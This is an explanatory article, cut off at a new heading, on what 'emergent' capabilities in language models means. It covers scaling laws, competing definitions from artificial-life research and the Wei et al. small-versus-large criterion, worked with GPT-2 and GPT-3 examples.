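# Emergent capabilities in AI systems and the problem of defining them by what builders foresaw

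## Training, scaling and the several meanings of "emergent"

In AI research, an emergent capability is roughly something a trained system can do although nobody designed it to. In 2019 OpenAI trained a language model, GPT-2, on a large collection of web pages from which its researchers had deliberately removed non-English pages. The model could still translate French into English, though poorly, and Radford, Wu and colleagues called the result "surprising to us" in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Calling that capability emergent might mean that nobody trained the model to translate, that nobody expected it to, or that a smaller model could not have done it.

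Journalists, researchers and members of the US Congress have all discussed emergent capabilities, often with some confusion about what the term means, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They are interested partly because there may be little time to prepare if a model acquires a dangerous skill that nobody could predict, such as hacking without human help.

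### What the builder specifies

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The product of these probabilities along a passage is the probability the model gives to the passage as a whole:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

A model's parameters are the numbers that determine these probabilities, and they start out random. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion. During training, the model runs over text, and at each position an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more likely. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens. A correct token given a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about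 1.39, and one given a probability of 1 has a loss of zero.

The builder chooses an objective (predict the next token), a network design and a body of text, but does not specify the model's capabilities. CSET explains that trained models learn that apples grow on trees and that the verb "bring" needs an object without anyone entering either fact, and that a new model's capabilities are "discovered, not designed".

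Radford and colleagues deliberately made no list of tasks for GPT-2 to learn, because they wanted to avoid assumptions about which tasks it would perform. They trained it on about 8 million documents from pages that Reddit users had linked to and found worthwhile. They argued that the model would learn tasks anyway, because ordinary text contains demonstrations of them. For example, a news report may quote a politician in French and then give the English. To predict the English words well, a model has to do something close to translating. More formally, such passages are a subset of all text, so a model that predicted all text as well as possible would also predict those passages as well as possible. The argument doesn't establish how close real training comes to that ideal, or for which tasks.

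Builders of current systems call this stage pre-training. In later stages, they aim at particular skills by showing the model examples of good answers or rewarding it for correct ones. The puzzle about emergence comes mostly from pre-training, where they do not aim at particular skills.

A capability is something a system can do to a stated standard under stated conditions, so finding out what a model can do requires a test that sets both. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, and a metric is the rule that turns the model's answers into a score. For GPT-2's translation, the benchmark was a standard set of French and English sentences. The metric was BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how far the words and phrases of a translation overlap with those of a human one. GPT-2 scored 5 from English to French and 11.5 from French to English. The best system that had learned without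 translated sentence pairs scored 33.5 from French to English. Whether a model that scores 11.5 "can translate" depends on the score required.

The conditions matter as much. Radford and colleagues gave the model several pairs of the form "English sentence = French sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign, and took whatever the model wrote next as its translation. This is few-shot prompting, which *LLM2IR* (2026), a paper on document retrieval, describes as giving the model a handful of worked examples in the prompt and then a new input. The examples do not change the model's parameters. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets a description of the task but no examples.

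### What a scaling law forecasts

Researchers measure the scale of a training run by the number of parameters in the model (N), the number of tokens it trains on (D), and the training compute (C), which is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. Training on one token takes about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction, so C ≈ 6ND.

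A model can therefore be smaller than another by parameter count but larger by training compute. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, under a twentieth as many, but was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training used about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, more than twice as many as GPT-3's.

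A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to scale, and its usual form is a power law. In the simplest version the loss is proportional to N raised to a small negative power. Kaplan and colleagues, who published the first well-known laws for language models in 2020, estimated that power at about −0.076, so that doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, a reduction of roughly 5 per cent. The version that largely replaced theirs comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted it in 2022 to more than 400 models. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, give it as

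L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E ≈ 1.69, A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. E is the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes, because text is not fully predictable. The next term is the penalty for having finitely many parameters, and the last is the penalty for having finitely much text. Putting in three models, each with 20 tokens per parameter (the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for a fixed compute budget), gives these values:

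| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.91 |

Each row uses a hundred times as much compute as the one above it. The first hundredfold increase reduces the loss by 0.45, and the next by only 0.22. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token (its geometric mean) rises from about 8 per cent to 12 and then to 15. Extrapolation works well for loss because the curve is smooth. A builder can train several small models, fit the formula, and estimate the loss of a far larger model before training it.

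The formula predicts loss but does not yet forecast any capability. The loss is an average over all the text in a sample, and very little of that text is, say, three-digit addition. A model could go from failing at addition to doing it reliably while the average hardly changed. No term in the formula stands for addition, French, or anything else a user might want. To predict a task score from a predicted loss of 2.13, researchers must also measure how loss relates to score, separately for each task.

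The relation also varies considerably from task to task. The best-known evidence comes from BIG-bench, a benchmark of 204 tasks that 450 researchers compiled, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). Scores on most tasks rose smoothly with model size, but on others they stayed near zero for a while and then jumped. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites an arithmetic task on which smaller models appeared incapable and accuracy suddenly began to climb after about 10²² FLOPs of training. That is close to the middle row of the table, and the loss formula has no abrupt change at that point.

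A model's score on a task can get worse as its loss falls, so someone who knew only the scaling law could wrongly expect improvement. van Duijn and colleagues describe a test called hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking given its odds. In the prompt's worked examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, but the question that follows involves a good bet that lost or a bad one that won. Smaller models score at about the level of guessing. At around 10²² training FLOPs, scores fall below that level, apparently because the models have become good enough at picking up patterns to pick up the misleading one.

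### Four uses of one word

"Emergent" entered the study of language models against this background, and it did not enter with one meaning. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, a critical review of common claims about large language models, found at least four uses of "emergent properties" in the research literature. (They treat "property" and "ability" as interchangeable there, and "capability" can stand for both.) On these uses, an emergent property is:

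- one that a model shows although nobody explicitly trained it for that. Their example is a description of GPT-3's few-shot performance as neither specifically trained for "nor anticipated to arise";
- one that the model learned from its pre-training data;
- one that smaller models lack and larger models have, which is the definition Wei and colleagues gave in 2022;
- one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, where the change is also sudden and comes at a scale that nobody could foresee.

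Each meaning of "emergent" requires different evidence. Researchers can check whether anyone trained a model for a task by examining the objective and the builder's choices, and whether the model learned it from the data by searching the data. Testing the claim about smaller and larger models requires giving the same test to a family of models of different sizes. Showing that an ability appears suddenly requires enough intermediate sizes to reveal the shape of the curve, and showing that it was unpredictable also requires a forecast that failed.

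GPT-2's ability to translate French fits two descriptions that Rogers and Luccioni list as opposites, "not explicitly trained for" and "learned from the data". Both can apply because a model can learn something from text that nobody intended to teach it. Nobody trained GPT-2 to translate, so the capability is emergent in the sense of "not explicitly trained for", but the model very probably learned it from the pre-training data. After seeing the result, Radford and colleagues ran a language detector over their collection and found about 10 megabytes of French that the filter had missed, roughly 1/500 of the amount researchers on unsupervised translation normally used. Some English pages also gave a French phrase with its meaning.

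Whether a capability appeared only with greater size depends on the standard used to judge it. OpenAI trained four versions, from 117 million parameters to 1.5 billion, and only the larger ones beat trivial methods on translation and question answering. The clearest figures are for question answering, where the smallest model did no better than the 1.0 per cent scored by always giving the most common answer to each type of question, while the largest got 4.1 per cent right. Someone who requires a model to beat a trivial method can say that only the large model had the capability, though someone who counts any correct answers might say that both had it to different degrees.

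Radford and colleagues report gradual, log-linear improvement across the tasks they tried, meaning that each multiplication of the model's size by a given factor added about the same amount to the score. They were surprised by how much the model had learned from so little French, rather than by any jump between sizes. The surprise was also narrow, since they had built GPT-2 on the speculation that a large enough model would learn whatever tasks its text demonstrated, and had only supposed that French was no longer among them.

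Most academic writing now defines emergence by comparing small models with large ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), calls this definition by Wei and colleagues the "most used in the academic literature" and is organised around it. The survey supports the claim with three citations and no count of papers, so this is an informed judgement rather than a measured result. It also describes a looser usage, which it associates with the media, in which "emergent" covers anything a model picks up implicitly during pre-training and then does from a few examples in the prompt.

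Texts from 2026 support the survey. In their textbook, van Duijn and colleagues define emergent abilities as capabilities that smaller models do not have and that "appear suddenly" once model size or compute crosses a threshold. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) likewise describes performance that stays at chance level up to a certain size and then improves rapidly. Both make suddenness part of the word's meaning, whereas *LLM2IR* only distinguishes absent from present capabilities.

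Writers still use the term in its other senses, sometimes switching between them within a page. Wei's later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, repeats the definition by size, then says such abilities are interesting because one cannot easily predict them from smaller models and because the trainer never explicitly specified them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* contrasts the general improvement that researchers expect from scale with the emergent capabilities that surprise even a system's designers. In an older and much broader sense, from the study of complex systems, behaviour is emergent when a whole shows it and it is hard to work out from the parts. CSET points out that every ability of a neural network is emergent in that sense.

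In April 2026 Anthropic described a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. It did so 181 times in a test where the company's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, write that they did not explicitly train the model for this and that the capabilities "emerged as a downstream consequence" of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They do not compare model sizes or say that the result surprised them, and a company can expect a capability it has not trained for.

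## Emergence as surprise to the builder

On the foresight-based definition, a capability is emergent if a given predictor did not foresee it before the system was built. That predictor is usually taken to be the builder, so Mythos Preview's hacking skill counts as emergent only if Anthropic did not foresee it.

The idea predates language models. It took shape in artificial life, a field whose researchers write simple rules for simulated creatures or small robots and study what they do. By the late 1990s these researchers were calling many results emergent, and some of them thought the word was overused. In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère complained of a double standard in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*. A programmer debugs a bank's accounting program when it does something unexpected, but researchers may report "emergent behavior" when a society of simulated agents does the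 same, without looking for the cause. The paper offered no formal definition of emergence but proposed a test, modelled on Alan Turing's test for intelligence, so that researchers could settle particular cases while the argument about the concept went on.

### Design, observation and surprise

The test involves a designer and an observer, who can be the same person. A system displays emergent behaviour if three conditions hold:

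- Design: the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language L1.
- Observation: the observer knows the design fully, but describes the behaviour of the whole running system over time, in a language L2.
- Surprise: L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between the rules written in L1 and the behaviour described in L2 is not obvious to the observer, who therefore feels surprise.

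"Language" here means little more than a vocabulary. Langton's ant, one of the cases Ronald and colleagues discuss, shows the gap between the two vocabularies. The ant moves over a grid of black and white cells. On a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right; on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. These two rules are the whole of L1, and they make the next move easy to work out. After thousands of moves, the ant starts to lay down a "highway", a strip of fixed width whose pattern repeats in one direction without end. Neither rule includes a term for a strip or a pattern. Someone who knows both rules still has to run the ant to find the highway, and Ronald and colleagues count it as emergent. The case is useful because it involves no chance or hidden information, so the observer's surprise cannot come from ignorance of the design.

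In 1987 Craig Reynolds published a program that simulates a flock of birds. Each bird follows three rules: steer away from neighbours that are too close, turn towards their average heading, and move towards their average position. A flock that meets an obstacle splits smoothly around it and rejoins. Ronald and colleagues write that this was a clear case of emergence at the time, but that by 1999 one could argue it no longer passed the test, because computer graphics had made the technique so familiar. The program itself had not changed, and they accept that the verdict depends on how sophisticated the observer is.

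If "emergent" means surprising to the builder, a capability can stop being emergent once builders come to expect it, even if the system hasn't changed. Doctors use "unexplained" in a similar way. An illness stops being unexplained when someone finds the cause, even if the patient's condition stays the same. Both words differ from a physical property like mass, which doesn't depend on what anyone knows or expects. A claim that a capability is emergent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom and when.

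Ronald and colleagues also discuss a wall-following robot. The roboticist Luc Steels gave it two simple behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, which together made it travel alongside a wall. Steels called this emergent because the robot never senses its distance from the wall as a constant and its program doesn't use that category. He defines a behaviour as emergent if describing it requires categories that aren't needed to describe its components. Ronald and colleagues agree that the language of design (L1) and the language of observation (L2) differ here, but they deny that there is any surprise, because anyone who knows that the robot seeks walls and avoids obstacles can work out roughly where it will end up.

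Here the robot's behavior is emergent under one definition but not the other, even though there is no disagreement about what the robot does. The argument for requiring surprise is that it excludes trivial cases, which easily meet Steels's criterion. For example, a heater and a thermostat together keep a room's temperature steady, and neither one's description includes the word "steady", but few people would want a special word for the result.

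### Surprise relative to a model

A definition of emergence based on surprise is hard to check because surprise is a feeling. Peter Cariani, who studied adaptive devices, had already proposed a more exact idea, emergence relative to a model, in which behaviour is emergent when it departs from what an observer's model of the system predicts. Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997), in *Detection and emergence*, divide the process into three periods. First the model predicts the system correctly, then the behaviour departs from the prediction, and finally the observer restores predictability by adopting a new model, which either combines the old variables in a new way or measures something new.

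Bonabeau and Dessalles take their examples from astronomy. Kepler's laws let an astronomer replace a long table of a comet's positions with a short description, such as an ellipse. If the comet strays from any path the laws allow, the astronomer has to list its positions again. The description becomes short again once the astronomer finds a remedy, which may be a new observation (another body is pulling on the comet) or a new calculation (Einstein's formula in place of Newton's). Bonabeau and Dessalles measure this by relative complexity, roughly the length of the description an observer can give of the system with the tools available. Relative complexity rises when the model fails, and on their account emergence occurs when it falls again.

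Bonabeau and Dessalles would therefore place emergence at the moment the observer repairs the model, whereas Ronald and colleagues withdraw the label once the observer has closed the gap. The two accounts disagree about flocking, because its three rules are the kind of compact new model that Bonabeau and Dessalles have in mind. More importantly, they agree that emergence depends on how somebody's model of the system changes over time. "Emergence does not lie in the system itself", Bonabeau and Dessalles write, and a model can change without affecting the system.

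The physicist James Crutchfield reached a similar view from the study of chaos. A chaotic system follows exact equations, and each state leads to one definite next state, yet nobody can forecast it far ahead. Crutchfield (1994), in *The Calculi of Emergence*, asks of such cases "for whom has the emergence occurred?" The system's state cannot find its own behaviour unpredictable. The novelty is there for an observer who can neither measure the starting point finely enough nor compute fast enough, and whose predictions therefore fail. He adds a historical point. Scientists at first denied that there were patterns in certain oscillating chemical reactions and in highly turbulent fluids, and the experiments did not start to behave differently once scientists came to appreciate the patterns. (Crutchfield did not think that this was all there was to emergence. He also defined an "intrinsic" kind,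 in which the system itself makes use of the new pattern, as traders in a market use the prices that their trading has produced.)

Crutchfield's emphasis on limited observers matters for applying Cariani's idea to AI, a move Cariani himself would have resisted. His dissertation, *On the Design of Devices with Emergent Semantic Functions* (1989), argues that computers have "completely nonemergent behavior" because their digital and symbolic nature specifies them completely. This is partly right, since an observer with GPT-3's code, its data and the random numbers used in training could in principle reproduce GPT-3 exactly, and nothing it did would depart from that observer's model of it. But the observer can only use such a model by carrying out the training, which means building the system. A forecast made beforehand has to use less computation and less detail than the system it forecasts,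 so it can fail even when the system is fully specified, as with Langton's ant, which is also a digital program.

### Three grades of surprise

Engineers often use components that surprise them, and a mild surprise should not be classed with a shock. In their 2000 paper *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, Ronald and Sipper therefore distinguish three grades. Classical engineering aims at "unsurprise". An engineer designing a motel from prefabricated rooms can use theory to predict how the building will behave, and goes back and forth between the client's wishes and the plans until they match. "Unsurprising surprise" stays within known bounds, and the engineer expects it, like someone planning their own surprise birthday party. In "surprising surprise", the engineer is completely taken aback.

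They illustrate the last two with an invented story. A town hires an engineer to build a neural-network scanner that will recognise known troublemakers at the door of city hall. It recognises 98.5 per cent of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3 per cent on its first day at the door. She eventually traces the failure to a change in the lighting, which explains it in L2, the vocabulary of inputs and outputs. She cannot explain it in L1, the vocabulary of artificial neurons and connection strengths, and her only remedy is to retrain the network on the spot.

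The story also shows a difference that the 1999 test blurs, between being unable to explain a system's behaviour and being unable to predict it. In the laboratory, the engineer could not explain why the scanner worked, but she knew from tests what to expect. Ronald and Sipper hold that such a network is emergent even when it works as designed, because the gap between L1 and L2 persists. By Cariani's standard, nothing emerged until the scanner reached the door and its behaviour departed from her expectations.

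For language models, the choice between these readings determines whether "emergent" distinguishes some capabilities from others. Nobody can trace GPT-2's French, or its English, to particular values among its 1.5 billion parameters the way an engineer can trace a motel to its plans. If a missing explanation were enough, every capability of every large network would be emergent. Ronald and Sipper come close to saying this when they remark that if a complex task can only be vaguely specified, any solution will be surprising and will pass the test. "Predict the next token of any text" is about as vague a specification of translation or chess as one could give. The foresight-based definition therefore works best when "surprise" means a failed or missing expectation, whether or not the builder can explain the result afterwards.

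Read this way, the definition has a practical use that its rivals lack. *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001), a later version of the argument, proposes that a company should review its products before launch, and that any technology diagnosed as emergent should trigger a stricter check of how the company has tested it. People trust classical methods because these rest on theories whose limits are known. A product without such a theory may do equally well in tests, but its maker cannot say under what conditions it will stop behaving well. Deciding how much testing is enough therefore requires knowing what the builder could and could not foresee, which a description of the product's behaviour alone doesn't provide.

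### From flocks to language models

In 2021 Bommasani and colleagues applied this idea to GPT-3, describing its few-shot performance as an emergent property "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise" (quoted in Rogers and Luccioni). This is probably the best-known statement of the foresight-based definition in writing about large models.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict tokens and did not reward it for learning from examples in a prompt, but it is harder to say that the builders did not foresee this ability. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) note that GPT-2 could already pick up a task from its prompt, though it did so badly. They argue that loss falls smoothly with scale, that lower loss goes with better scores on many tasks, and that learning from a prompt depends on skills the model has absorbed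 into its parameters. They conclude that it is "plausible" that this kind of learning would also improve strongly with scale, and they present GPT-3, with ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its type, as a test of that hypothesis.

The results supported the hypothesis. On CoQA, a benchmark of conversational question answering, GPT-2 had scored 55, and GPT-3 scored 85 with examples in its prompt. Across 42 benchmarks, scores also rose faster with model size when the prompt included several examples than when it included none, as one would expect if larger models are better at learning from the prompt.

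Bommasani and colleagues may be partly right that few-shot learning was unanticipated. Brown and colleagues called improvement with scale "plausible" but did not say how much to expect, and a builder can expect improvement and still be astonished by its size. Their hypothesis also appears in the same paper as the results, so it is weaker evidence of foresight than a dated forecast would be. Still, they trained a very expensive model partly to see whether this capability would grow. If few-shot learning was unanticipated, it was unanticipated by other people or at an earlier date. The standard example of a capability that nobody foresaw therefore needs the same qualification as flocking.

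Better support comes from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), written by a group that included several of GPT-3's builders, by then working at Anthropic. The paper argues that large models combine highly predictable general performance with much less predictable specific capabilities. A company can calculate what a given improvement in loss will cost, which makes large investments less risky, but it is much harder to predict what the model will be able to do. For example, only the largest versions of GPT-3 can add three-digit numbers. In a family of Google models that write short programs, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent when the number of parameters doubled from 68 to 138 billion, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

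Their explanation of how a smooth total can hide an abrupt part is that any one task is a "tiny slice" of everything the model assigns probabilities to. The arithmetic is simple. Sort the tokens of a large sample of text into k kinds, let wᵢ be the share of tokens that belong to kind i, and let Lᵢ be the loss on them. The overall loss is then

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ

Suppose one token in a million completes an addition problem, and a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. The loss on those tokens falls from ln 100, or 4.61, to about 0.01, but the overall loss falls by only a millionth of that difference, 0.0000046. By the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters at a fixed ratio of text to parameters lowers the overall loss by 0.22, nearly 50,000 times as much. Nobody watching the overall loss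 could have noticed that the model had learned to add.

Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's abilities to forecasting the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. The comparison works because averages smooth out sudden changes that happen at different points. If a thousand skills each appeared suddenly at a different model size, their average would climb in small steps and look like a smooth curve.

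The argument removes a reason for thinking that sudden changes are impossible, but it gives no reason to think that any particular skill will arrive suddenly. Ganguli and colleagues say it isn't clear when or why such jumps happen. The argument also doesn't show that the jumps are unpredictable in principle. A forecaster interested in addition could ignore L and follow Lᵢ for addition alone through a series of smaller models. This might not work, and it requires the forecaster to have thought of addition beforehand.

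Ganguli and colleagues make a further argument for this point, and it seems to support the foresight-based definition better than the jumps do. People can type anything into a language model, so whole areas of competence may stay unknown until somebody happens to enter an input that requires them. Even after training, the creators "may not be aware of most" of what the model can do. The video game *AI Dungeon* used a version of GPT-3 that its makers had adapted for fantasy role-playing. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject, so a product apparently designed for one purpose gave them general access to GPT-3.

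To show how a harmful skill could go unnoticed, Ganguli and colleagues had their own models predict whether defendants would reoffend, a task they think no language model should perform. They used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with short descriptions taken from an earlier experiment on human volunteers. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS, a program designed to score this risk. When the description included race, the model's rate of false alarms was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

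Accuracy improved with size in this experiment without any sharp jump like the one in addition. A definition that requires suddenness would exclude this ability, whereas the foresight-based definition includes it if the builders had no idea that the model could do this. It is less clear whether that condition holds, since Ganguli and colleagues do not record what score they expected, and researchers seldom run an experiment like this without some suspicion of the result. Their broader claim does not depend on it. They expect larger models to bring new skills, some of them harmful, but cannot list them, which is an example of what Ronald and Sipper call unsurprising surprise.

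### Poor analysis

In a 1998 textbook, the roboticist Ronald Arkin raised the most natural objection to defining emergence as surprise to the builder. He observed that what a robot does often surprises its designer, but asked whether the surprise comes from "a shortcoming of the analysis" of the robot's building blocks and how they work together, or from something else. In another passage he pointed out that the functions coordinating a robot's behaviours are algorithms, which "contain no surprises", and asked why nobody can predict the result exactly.

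If a capability is emergent whenever the builder failed to foresee it, a lazy builder will produce more emergent capabilities than a careful one from the same model, because the term then measures how little work the builder did.

Ronald and colleagues answer that a passing surprise doesn't count, because people are easily surprised, "as any novice magician will attest". Their test is how hard the observer must work to get from the rules to the behaviour. They liken passing surprise to the impression of intelligence that a chatty computer program gives until its user thinks about the conversation. The wall-following robot fails the test because a moment's thought explains its behaviour, while the ant passes because its behaviour stays puzzling however hard the observer thinks. The test excludes surprises that a builder could dispel with a little thought, but it doesn't specify how much effort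 a builder must make before a surprise counts. The flocking example suggests that it can take years of a whole profession's experience.

Persistence also needs some adjustment once surprise means failed expectation, because nobody goes on failing to expect a capability after seeing it. People may still be unable to say how anyone could have predicted it from what the builder knew before training. If the builder looks back and finds that an hour with the training data would have settled the question, it has learned something about its own procedures. If it still finds no way to predict the result from the old information, Arkin's "something else" begins to look like the better diagnosis.

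The second part of the reply is more useful in practice. Ronald and colleagues write that an author who accepts Cariani's view would want to document her expectations before diagnosing emergence. They suggest recasting the test as "Design (Expectations), Observation, Surprise". A written expectation guards against claiming afterwards to have known all along, or claiming astonishment because it makes a better story. To be useful, it would have to specify the capability, the standard and the conditions, since "the model will probably get better at languages" is compatible with almost any score.

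Few builders of the early language models recorded what they expected their models to do, but their actions can sometimes indicate it. Radford and colleagues said they were surprised that GPT-2 could translate French. That alone is only their testimony, but they had also filtered pages in other languages out of the training data, so they presumably did not expect the model to translate French.

Even a careful written record can show that a forecast was wrong, but it contains nothing about questions nobody asked. If a model turns out to play chess, a builder who wrote "the model will not play chess" and one who never thought about chess have both failed to foresee it, but only the first made a prediction that the model's behaviour contradicted. On a strict reading of Cariani, the second builder's model of the system was incomplete rather than mistaken. Ganguli and colleagues' argument about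 open-ended inputs mostly concerns cases of the second kind, so the foresight-based definition must include them to cover the capabilities that worry people most.

### Text that nobody read

Rogers and Luccioni object that the phrase "not explicitly trained for" can mean two things. The first is that the model never saw training data for the property in question. They know of no evidence that any language model has an emergent property in this sense, because there is no method for determining how much relevant text, or what kind, contributed to a given output. When companies keep their training data secret, the question can't be answered. The second is that a property can be emergent even if the model did train on it, "as long as the developers were unaware of it". In that case, they say, training a language model amounts to "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web".

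Their example is chess. ChatGPT can produce plausible-looking moves, though they are often illegal. The Web is full of transcripts of chess games, so a model trained to continue text from the Web ought to be able to continue one. Someone who had never considered this might call the ability emergent, but they would be surprised only because they did not know, or had forgotten, what was in the data.

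The 1999 test partly guards against this, because its observer must know the design fully. For a language model, the design surely includes the training text, since changing the text changes what the model learns. A builder who has never checked whether the text includes chess doesn't meet that condition. Taken literally, however, the condition would rule out every large model, because no one could read all the training text. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 225 billion words. At 250 words a minute, a person reading day and night would need about 1,700 years to read them. A builder can search the text much faster, but only for things it has thought of.

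A reasonable compromise is to count a surprise only if it remains after a search of the training data for demonstrations of the skill. This rule excludes ChatGPT's plausible-looking chess moves. GPT-2's French is harder to classify. Radford and colleagues found enough French in the data to explain how the model could have learned any at all, but so little that its ability was still somewhat surprising.

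Rogers and Luccioni's objection also has less force against capabilities defined by a standard. A builder who has found every chess game in the training data still has to play against the model to learn how well it plays and how often it breaks the rules. Two models of different sizes can learn different amounts from the same transcripts. The transcripts contain almost nothing but legal moves, so an inventory of the data would hardly have led anyone to expect a model that often makes illegal ones. Training a model does reveal, at great expense, some of what is on the Web, but it also reveals how much of that a model of a given size can learn.

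## Emergence as an ability absent from small models and present in large ones

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. This is the most used definition in academic work, and it does not refer to the builder or to anybody's expectations.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) takes the idea from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and traces it to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that a change in quantity can produce phenomena that are different in kind. Steinhardt's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) replied to the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which defined emergent behaviour as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed".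 Steinhardt thought this better described a self-organising system. He took emergence to mean that behaviour changes qualitatively as some quantity varies, as when ice melts because the temperature rises. One of his examples was arithmetic in GPT-3, which appears over a thirtyfold increase in model size.

Steinhardt's *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (January 2022) defines emergence as any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, whether sudden or gradual, and reserves "phase transition" for sharp changes. A chain reaction in uranium is sharp, while workers in a growing society specialise more gradually. His examples from computing include falling storage costs, which made it practical to learn translation from millions of sentences instead of writing rules by hand. The price of a gigabyte fell from over $100,000 in 1981 to about $9,000 in 1990, and IBM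 published its first statistical translation model in 1988, although the idea of statistical translation dated from 1949.

Wei and colleagues adapt Steinhardt's wording and restrict it to the scale of language models. They don't mention suddenness in their one-sentence definition either, but they do when they describe what emergence looks like.

### Near chance, then a rise

A scaling plot shows each model as a point, with training compute on the horizontal axis and the score on some task on the vertical axis. If a capability improves steadily, the points climb from left to right. If it is emergent in the sense of Wei and colleagues, the points stay near chance until compute reaches some threshold, then rise well above chance. Chance is 25 per cent on questions with four options and almost zero on a task where the model has to write out the answer.

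GPT-3's arithmetic is the standard example. Brown and colleagues tested eight versions of the model, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Each prompt contained 50 worked examples and then a new sum, and an answer counted only if every digit was right. These are the percentages of 2,000 random sums that each version got right, with training compute as Wei and colleagues list it:

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
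|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.1 | 0.45 |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 8.9 | 0.75 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 11.9 | 0.90 |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 55.5 | 8.4 |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100 | 80.4 |

Ganguli and colleagues put accuracy on three-digit addition at under 1 per cent for any model below 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. The largest model had probably not memorised the answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the test's 2,000 three-digit sums in two common formats and found only 17. Many of the model's wrong answers also came from failing to carry a 1, as one would expect if it was calculating them.

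Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging at 13 billion parameters, where GPT-3 got about one sum in twelve right. They list four- and five-digit arithmetic as emerging at 175 billion, where the model got 25.5 per cent of four-digit additions and 9.3 per cent of five-digit additions right. They therefore count an ability as "present" once the score is clearly above chance, though most people would require a much higher score before saying that a system can add. Requiring 80 per cent would move the threshold for three-digit addition from 13 billion parameters to 175 billion.

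Their list has more than twenty other entries, including:

- recognising toxic online comments, which emerged in DeepMind's Gopher at 7.1 billion parameters and 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs;
- MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects such as history and law, which emerged in GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs;
- TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen to mislead GPT-3, which emerged in Gopher at 280 billion parameters and 5.0 × 10²³ FLOPs.

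The list also includes techniques that help only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, improved scores on mathematical word problems only once Google's LaMDA reached 68 billion parameters and 1.3 × 10²³ FLOPs.

These entries show that a capability is missing at one size and present at another, but not always how performance changed in between. On MMLU, Gopher scored close to chance at 7.1 billion parameters and 60 per cent at 280 billion. DeepMind had no Gopher model between those sizes, and the larger one used about 43 times as much compute. The scores could have jumped somewhere in that gap or climbed steadily across it, and either would satisfy the one-sentence definition.

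### A comparison that others can repeat

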